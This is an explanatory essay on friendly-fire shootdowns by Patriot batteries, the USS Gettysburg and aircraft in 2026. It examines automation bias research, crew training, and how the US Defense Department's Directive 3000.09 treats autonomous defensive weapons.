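The quickest changes were restrictions on how Patriot could be used. According to Trench Art, after White's death commanders barred crews from putting launchers on fully automatic and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Hawley adds that the Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, barred crews from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so he thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and luckily no more Iraqi missiles came. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

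The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed longer-term changes, including software to classify objects better and match tracks from different radars, and satellite radio to connect battalion command centres with the higher headquarters that identify targets and authorise fire. The radio would have been most useful on 2 April, when the battalion's own picture was wrong. It would not by itself have fixed the weak link in the Tornado's case, which was between the battery and its battalion.

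The British board made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The head of RAF Strike Command addressed the gap left by the ground test, adding that every aircraft should have its IFF checked by radio after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should respond to every type of IFF failure.

The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, a repaired Mode 4, and more operator control over what a Patriot battery does. Giving operators more control required new software, displays and training. The Army added more oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when the testers departed from the script.

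## What the Patriot reviews found about crews and automation

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, emailed the Army Research Laboratory about the Patriot shootdowns. He asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Army boards of inquiry had already examined the details of the two incidents, but according to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how air defenders had reached the point where such incidents were almost inevitable.

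Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' papers, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train and operate. In October they briefed Vane on two main findings, which they called undisciplined automation and automation misuse.

### Leftover jobs and trusting crews

In undisciplined automation, engineers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operators. On Patriot, the operators' main remaining job was to watch the computer and overrule it when it was wrong. Hawley found that during design and testing, the developers had paid little attention to what the remaining jobs were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together. The first Patriot was only a step beyond the older Hawk missile system, but each upgrade moved the operators a little further from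 controlling the system towards supervising it. The Army kept assessing Patriot as if people still ran it by hand, largely by asking experienced users what they thought of the controls and displays.

The team used "automation misuse" to mean the crews' automation bias, which Hawley blamed on the Army more than on the crews. The Army's air defenders had a culture of "trusting the system without question", and they taught air battles as a series of drills, much as they taught equipment setup. The Army had cut operators' training after the 1991 Gulf War, and it often put inexperienced people in key posts. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

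Hawley was not a neutral investigator, since he had warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). The review's supporting report, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), has the same title as his unpublished paper of 1992. Vane had also given much of the diagnosis in his request, where he complained of crews' "absolute trust in automation". But the Army board criticised the same training, and the Defense Science Board made similar recommendations a month after the briefing, calling for crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

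The crews trusted the system based on what they knew, and nobody had told them about the misclassifications seen in tests. They did not trust it completely, since crews and contractors dismissed nearly all of the false tracks that Riggs reported.

### How supervision fails

Supervising the computer is hard mainly because it is usually right. For most of a shift, operators have no reason to intervene, and their attention fades. Hawley describes sustained vigilance as hard mental work and thinks that expecting it of people who monitor automated systems is unrealistic. Long stretches without a mistake also make checking seem pointless, so operators begin to skip checks.

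Operators lose skill as well, because someone who watches a computer classify tracks gets little practice at classifying them. When something unusual happens, operators notice it later and take longer to regain control. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Simulator sessions can slow the loss, but the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in are the hardest to simulate.

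The crew then has to make up for lost attention and skill in very little time. Hawley says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British board said about a minute. Suppose a crew needs five seconds to take in an alert, ten to call up the target's flight data and 20 to reach headquarters. It could do all three in a minute, but in ten seconds it could not finish calling up the data. More information does not necessarily help. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) warns that more sources and a faster pace put heavier mental demands on people who supervise several processes at once.

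In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless the operator stops it, so an operator who is distracted, out of practice or too slow fails to prevent a shot. The same operator would fail to shoot in semi-automatic mode, because the system waits for an order to fire.

If the computer wrongly marks a share *e* of friendly tracks as targets, and the crew catches a share *c* of those errors in time, then

share of friendly tracks fired on = *e*(1 − *c*).

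In an invented example, a computer misidentifies one friendly track in 100 and the crew catches 90% of the errors, so one friendly track in 1,000 ends in a launch. If the computer improves to one error in 500 but the crew relaxes and catches only 40%, 1.2 tracks in 1,000 end in a launch, and the better computer has made the system slightly worse. In this example, that happens only if the crew's catch rate falls below 50%, and a more accurate computer will often be safer overall. But people do tend to relax when an aid is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

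Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". In the formula, *c* has fallen to zero, and the operator-supervised weapon has become unsupervised although nobody has changed its settings or rules. He says the official requirement for "positive human control" has had little effect on air defence because officials consider it met whenever somebody is sitting at the console. Paul Scharre of CNAS, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described such supervision to Breaking Defense as "the illusion of human judgment".

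Hawley's conclusion goes too far as a description of 2003, because the crews caught many errors. But it applies to more than the automatic mode. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Requiring an operator's consent adds little protection if the operator always gives it.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

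Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation-bias error, citing the engineer Mary Cummings's work on decision aids for urgent tasks. People make errors of omission when they miss something because the computer did not point it out, and errors of commission when they follow the computer's wrong advice.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in a basic flight simulator, in an experiment that Aviation Today (2000) describes. They split 80 student volunteers into two groups, one with an automated aid and one with only the flight instruments. The students with the aid responded to far fewer of the events they were supposed to catch.

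*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's responses to identical events with and without an aid. It found that people with the aid did modestly better whenever it worked properly, but that the aid itself, rather than general carelessness, caused the errors of omission. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails. If an aid raises the share of events that people handle correctly by five percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 points when it fails, it does more good than harm as long as it fails on fewer than one event in nine. An air defence crew would need a much lower failure rate if one kind of mistake kills an aircrew.

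The second person in a Patriot battery may not be much of a safeguard. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow bad advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice but did not reduce how often they missed events. This is discouraging for the automatic mode, where the crew often has to notice a mistake without any prompt.

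Threatening people with blame may not work either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern airliners and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there, much as sailors on the *Vincennes* remembered a descent that had not happened.

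### Taking advice about aircraft

The pilots and students in these experiments were not identifying military targets. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) came closer to that task with an online experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

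People who knew least about AI switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, while those who got every round right switched 18% of the time.

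Switching is a poor measure of bias, though, because half the advice was correct. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing can reasonably listen to someone else, particularly an adviser they believe is well tested.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public's, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

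The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but they accept that they can't prove it. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small amount of course credit.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they heard that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But the Army gave Patriot crews a misleading account of a system with known faults, and anyone who based their trust on that account would have trusted the system too much.

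The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of their rounds, but that figure is probably inflated. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. Random advice should have contradicted the first answer in about half of those, or 262, yet the paper counts 516. The 44% therefore seems to include many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed and there was nothing to reject.

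### Israeli personnel and a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides better evidence of distrust. According to its abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of an AI system that helps select targets and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

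In a separate project, the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. It too found that they did not necessarily give weight to data from an AI aid.

These results weaken the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, but they are less reassuring about air defence. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to order a strike that might kill civilians, so a cautious person had reason to doubt the system and refuse. In a Patriot crew, a cautious person has reason to fire, because the crew may die if it doubts the system when it sees a missile coming towards it. Reluctance to approve strikes also doesn't show that people judge them accurately, since some of the strikes they refuse may be justified. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

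### How much the comparison with Aegis can show

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis in a study published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, focusing on organisations rather than individuals. They argue that the same kind of technology can produce different habits depending on an organisation's guidance and training, since the Army relies more on automation and the Navy more on its sailors.

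The comparison supports that modest claim, but it can't show that the Navy's approach is safer. The *Vincennes* killed 290 people under that approach, and in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18. The CSET brief has no figures for how many friendly aircraft each service tracked, so it gives no error rates to compare. The circumstances also differed. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were waiting for ballistic missiles, sometimes with poor communications, while the *Vincennes* had a full combat team aboard and was in a gunfight.

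Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite error, in which people disregard a correct machine. The crew did misread and misreport correct data from Aegis, but they did not reject a clear warning that the target was an airliner, because the track still carried the label "unknown assumed enemy". Kahn and colleagues therefore give the system too much credit when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner and that the crew did not seem to recognise this.

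Hawley describes how operators who don't trust the automation may insist on checking each target during a saturation attack until missiles get through. False alarms can naturally lead to such distrust. In the earlier hypothetical example of 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, a crew that ignored every missile symbol would nearly always be right, but it would let all nine missiles through. The officers who held fire in April 2003, when 15 false missiles filled their screen, were right to distrust the system, but they would have needed some other way to recognise a real missile among them.

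### Consent, practice and turnover

The Army tried to stop the automatic mode from firing by default. After the shootdowns, some units kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that the Army replaced this practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. If the crew is inattentive, the system doesn't fire, and readying a launcher can no longer release a missile by itself, as happened with the F/A-18. The setting may also make training more useful because it prompts the crew for a decision on each target, and Skitka's crew experiment suggests that people can learn to refuse bad advice more easily than they can learn to notice a mistake unprompted.

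The Army also reconsidered who should decide whether to fire. It reasoned that two people in a van could no longer handle engagements alone, so it tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the room from which an Aegis crew fights. The centre would have to give a clearer picture of the air battle quickly, because a ballistic missile leaves little time.

Hawley's team watched a battalion prepare for a 2006 test of the centre and of software meant to fix the faults of 2003. The soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required performance. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still too frequent during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links. Because the crews were poorly prepared, the test could not show how much of the trouble came from the software. Army evaluators did conclude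 that operators needed more training to use the new software than the Army's standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software barely addressed this problem.

The team's main proposal was a different kind of training. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) addresses how to prepare people to supervise automated systems. The team later worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate "deliberate practice", using expert operators as instructors. Hawley wanted trainees to work through hard cases until they understood how the system reached its conclusions, because he thought operators who know only drills handle unfamiliar situations as poorly as the software does. He reports good results from the demonstration but gives no figures. Units could get extra training equipment afterwards,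 but the Army did little to change how it taught. After a later test, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, also said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Better courses would also do little for operators who soon move to another job. Hawley says it takes several years of full-time work to become competent on a system like Patriot, but the Army's routine postings rarely leave people in one position that long.

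By 2017 he saw some progress. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, trainees practised incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them how to question a classification. But courses were not much longer, operators still moved on too soon, and the same kinds of error still appeared when tests departed from the script. Research offered limited help with training. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues note that studies of supervisory control in air and missile defence have dealt mostly with equipment design.

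Under the current rule, crews fire manually at aircraft, but they still need better training because someone has to notice when the computer mislabels an aircraft as a missile.

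## USS Gettysburg in 2024 and the aircraft losses of 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea because its crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. Patriot crews had made a similar mistake in 2003, but the Navy relied more on people to identify aircraft with the *Gettysburg*'s Aegis system than the Army did with Patriot.

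A year later the Navy published a 152-page investigation with many passages blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for pointing out a mistake and persisting until someone acts. Reporters who read the redacted report described further problems, including equipment that had been failing for weeks.

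### Jets and missiles in the same sky

The *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the ships around the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman*, which had come to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had been with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. Air Force Times reports that an official in the group told investigators the group never got the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

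On 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked targets in Yemen. The *Gettysburg* had not been involved in planning the attack, and its watch team did not understand the strike's timing, how the jets would return, or how the Houthis might respond. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. That night the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

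Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The change put more friendly jets in the air when the crew had good reason to expect missiles. Houthi forces had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023.

### How the jets became "unknown"

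An Aegis crew can recognise a friendly jet in several ways, and most of them were unreliable that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the faults. The ship's IFF equipment failed intermittently. It sometimes left old replies on the screen and sometimes did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that only friendly forces can answer. Link 16, the data link over which aircraft report their own position and identity, had been getting worse for weeks and had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

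The ship's main radar had a gap too, because the crew had to reduce its coverage to avoid harming a helicopter that was landing on the cruiser. They restored full coverage only shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye radar plane overhead could have filled the gap, but its radar was also malfunctioning.

The watch changed while the jets were on their way back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Some radio messages went unacknowledged during the return, and people on the *Gettysburg* believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

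A lack of an IFF reply is strong evidence only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. Suppose that before sending the IFF question, a crew thinks an approaching track has a probability *p* of being a missile. If missiles never answer and a share *s* of friendly aircraft appear silent, then after a silence

probability of a missile = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

The figures in the table are invented.

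| Crew's estimate before the IFF check | If 2% of friends appear silent | If 50% of friends appear silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 97% |

A crew that does not know its IFF is faulty will use the middle column when it should use the right-hand one. In the first row the difference matters a lot, because a crew that thinks it has a one in three chance of killing its own pilots will probably look again. In the second row it hardly matters, because a crew that believes all its aircraft have landed will be almost certain that the track is a missile, even if it knows that half of friendly aircraft appear silent. Telling the new operators about the fault might therefore not have been enough unless someone also told them that jets were still in the air.

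### Two missiles in about a minute

The *Gettysburg* fired its first missile at 23:25 UTC (2:25 a.m. in the Red Sea) at an aircraft that had been refuelling others and was approaching the carrier to land. The aircraft's crew saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them.

About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The pilot switched on the afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed one to two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The Associated Press (2025) writes that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact. The aircrew's account does not rule this out, because a missile that has lost its guidance may look much like one that has missed when seen from the cockpit. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly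 jet but did not fire at it.

The admiral's staff could have intervened. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was overseeing the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. By then both missiles had long since hit or missed. On the cruiser, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

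### Who fired, and in what mode

Investigators treated both shots as the captain's decision. Press accounts of the redacted report do not name the Aegis mode, so it is not certain that a person released each missile, but a person probably did. Investigators wrote of the captain's "decision to shoot", and the ship tracked the third jet without firing, which suggests that someone was choosing among the targets. They might also have used those words if the captain had left the system in Auto-Special, the one Aegis mode that fires by itself, but that explanation fits their wording poorly.

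If a person did fire, the *Gettysburg* case resembles the *Vincennes* more than the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18. But Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* thought he was shooting at a piloted fighter, whereas the *Gettysburg*'s crew thought their targets were missiles, so they would have believed they were complying with a rule against attacking people.

### The people who knew

Investigators found that people on watch across the group had the information and the time to prevent the shootdown. Some of those who had the right information either kept it to themselves or did not raise it forcefully enough. The finding undercuts the usual excuse for such accidents, that a missile attack leaves no time to check.

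In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes what this may have looked like. In his account, one operator on the *Gettysburg* had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. When the radar found the jet again, the ship labelled it a hostile missile, and the operator did not object. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, someone said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist.

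Eyer wrote this in February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its findings, and relied on unnamed sources. The Navy's investigation lists missing Mode 5 replies and trouble with the identity messages on Link 16, which supports his central technical claims. The stories about individual operators are consistent with the investigation's findings on forceful backup, but published accounts of the report do not confirm them.

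Eyer says that the ship's missile system sends an IFF query before every shot and will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If that is right, a working automatic check would have blocked the shot the captain ordered and saved the jet, which complicates the idea that automation was to blame. According to Eyer, the check failed because the ship's software sometimes delayed Mode 5 messages, a fault that the Navy's engineers had not disclosed to the crew. The Army had likewise not told its Patriot crews about misclassifications that testers had seen.

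The investigation also criticises the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. This was a form of automation bias, though the published accounts do not say that the computer had wrongly classified the jets as missiles. The crew believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so they expected any friendly jet to be labelled as friendly and took the absence of that label as evidence that a contact was not friendly.

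### Was it a reasonable mistake?

The investigation judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". That is harsher than the verdicts on the *Vincennes*, where the inquiry found no negligence, and on the Tornado, where Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement.

The investigators judged the decision against all the information "available" to the captain, which was more than he was aware of. They also wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. If the relevant facts never reached him, it is not obvious that he acted unreasonably on the facts he had. The investigators answered that he could have understood the state of his equipment and the weaknesses of his watch, and compensated for both.

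That answer is fair about the IFF, which had failed repeatedly during the deployment. A captain about to fire at contacts that had not replied can be expected to ask whether his ship would have received a reply. The answer is less fair about the rest. Nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and some of the faults came from software that the crew could not have repaired. Business Insider adds that tiredness may have played a part.

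In several statements, the Navy and its officers have spread the responsibility more widely. A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters that the problem behind the IFF failure affected ships across the fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown and has started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group.

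It is unclear whether the Navy punished the captain, Hodges. He left the ship in January 2025, and some newspapers write that the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. The Washington Times says he had finished a standard two-year tour, and Eyer also says the Navy did not fire him. The Navy says it held people accountable but declines to say how.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

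In 2026 the United States lost four more jets to friendly fire, apparently all from other aircraft. The first three, all F-15E two-seat fighter-bombers, went down over Kuwait in the first days of the war with Iran.

US Central Command (CENTCOM) gives the official American account in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026). It says "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the three jets at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March (just after 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait), during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

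Later press reports attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, although early accounts had blamed automated air defence. If the later reports are right, a pilot shot down three allied aircraft and no battery in automatic mode was involved. CENTCOM's phrase "air defenses" suggests a missile battery on the ground, but it also covers a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace, so it neither contradicts nor confirms those reports. The Associated Press was still using the phrase in December (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

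Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the US Congressional Research Service lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That classification does not establish how the losses happened. CENTCOM said in March that it was investigating, but no completed inquiry appears to have been published by early December. A finished report would need to explain how the shooter identified the first jet and whether he reconsidered before firing at the second and third.

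### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected. Iranian officials said that another US aircraft had hit it. Pitas and Lang (2026) report in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that CENTCOM gave the first public American explanation two days later. Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", shortly after Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces. An unnamed American official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16. Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet before the pilot ejected. CENTCOM's full investigation is continuing.

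The term "incorrect targeting" does not establish that the shooter mistook the F-16 for an enemy. On the day of CENTCOM's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would use the phrase in place of "friendly fire" for any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side. It could also cover a missile that was fired at a drone but homed in on the F-16. The shooter presumably had a pilot aboard, but CENTCOM's phrase "another U.S. aircraft" does not specify that.

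### Pilots make the same kind of mistake

In all three incidents, friendly aircraft were flying among drones and missiles, and over Kuwait there were also Iranian aircraft. This mix makes identification harder for any shooter. When jets return from a strike while cruise missiles and slow drones are in the air, speed, height and direction are less useful for telling them apart than they are for identifying ballistic missiles, so identification depends on radio replies, data links and flight plans.

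Air traffic was only part of the cause. With working equipment and a shared plan, the *Gettysburg*'s crew might have recognised the jets despite the traffic. Ten months earlier, a German warship in the Red Sea campaign had made the same kind of mistake. According to Business Insider, it fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, an uncrewed drone, but a radar malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the target.

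If the press reports about Kuwait are accurate, a ban on automatic fire would not have saved the F-15Es. It would probably not have saved the *Gettysburg*'s F/A-18 either. This weakens any argument that treats a friendly-fire shootdown as proof that automation was at fault. An automatic mode can still add errors of its own. In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, for example, a launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

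Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four American jets lost to apparent friendly fire in 2026, all apparently to other aircraft, while the *Gettysburg* destroyed one in 2024. These losses don't show whether warships or fighter crews have the higher error rate, because nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each had to identify. Suppose fighter crews identified 40,000 friendly aircraft and made four errors, a rate of one in 10,000. If warships identified 5,000 and made one error, their rate would be one in 5,000, twice as high. If they identified 20,000, it would be one in 20,000, half as high. These identification counts are invented, and any of them could be badly wrong.

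The number of errors depends on what is counted. Aircraft destroyed four friendly jets, and the ship destroyed one. Counting incidents instead gives two for the aircraft and one for the ship, since the Kuwaiti pilot may have misjudged a whole formation once. Counting friendly jets fired at gives four and two, because the ship also had a near miss. With so few cases, one more accident by either would change the ratio considerably.

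The comparison also doesn't show the effect of automatic fire, because a person probably fired in every one of these cases. The comparison is between pilots and a captain surrounded by screens. Measuring the effect of automatic fire would require comparing crews using manual and automatic modes against similar traffic, and counting both the missiles that got through and the friendly aircraft lost.

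## The American exemption for defensive autonomy

People probably fired the missiles in all the recent friendly-fire cases, but American policy lets defensive weapons fire on their own. The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon published in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. A reissue in 2017 changed nothing of substance, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The directive sets rules for designing, buying, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. It applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

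US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions exempt some defensive weapons from this review, provided that the weapons do not select people as targets. The 2023 version exempts more defensive weapons than the 2012 version.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The central requirement in both versions of the directive is that weapons must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The text does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. A commander who sets the limits of an automatic mode and switches it on may therefore have exercised enough judgment without approving individual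 shots.

Michael Horowitz, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop, though many officials and commentators believe it does. Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities when the 2023 version of the policy came out.

Most of the other requirements are practical. Developers must test weapons realistically against an enemy trying to defeat them, operators must be able to understand the controls, and lawyers must review each system. The 2023 version adds that a weapon must keep its engagements within a set area as well as a set time, and must stop or consult an operator if it can't. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits of time and place.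 Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also notes that the testing standard is softer. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence".

### Senior review

Senior review is in addition to the normal process for buying weapons. Under the 2023 version, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that tests reflect real conditions, and that operators understand the limits of the weapon's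 autonomy. Laboratory research and early experiments do not need this approval.

The review can end in a refusal, but the directive does not rule out any type of weapon in advance, as Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. A weapon that selected people on its own could go into service if the three officials approved it. Human Rights Watch argues that the policy should forbid such weapons outright. The case for individual reviews is that the danger depends on where and how a force uses a weapon, and officials reviewing a single weapon can examine this more closely than the drafters of a general ban could. But the officials do not publish their decisions, so the public has to trust their judgment.

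The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the officials involved can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 text provided for a request from all three reviewing officials. The 2012 waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

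It is unclear how often officials have used the process. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Each programme had therefore either fallen outside the requirement, for instance through an exemption, or received a waiver. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, officials declined to discuss individual weapons. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* is a legislative provision that would require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, but the notices would not show how many weapons had been exempted.

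### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The exemption for defensive autonomy covers the automatic modes of systems such as Patriot and Aegis. In 2012 a Department of Defense directive permitted the use of human-supervised weapons for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", that is, attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The 2023 version instead lists weapons that do not need senior review. The table compares the two versions, in which a "platform" is a ship, vehicle or aircraft.

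| | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Anything except people selected as targets | "Materiel targets" | Reworded; people still excluded |
| Place of the weapon | At the defended installation or on the defended platform | There, or elsewhere on a network | Wider |
| Thing defended | Installations and platforms with people | The same, plus deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Wider |
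| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same, but no such limit when defending uncrewed vehicles | Wider for uncrewed vehicles |
| Supervision | An operator who can intervene and stop an engagement | The same | None |

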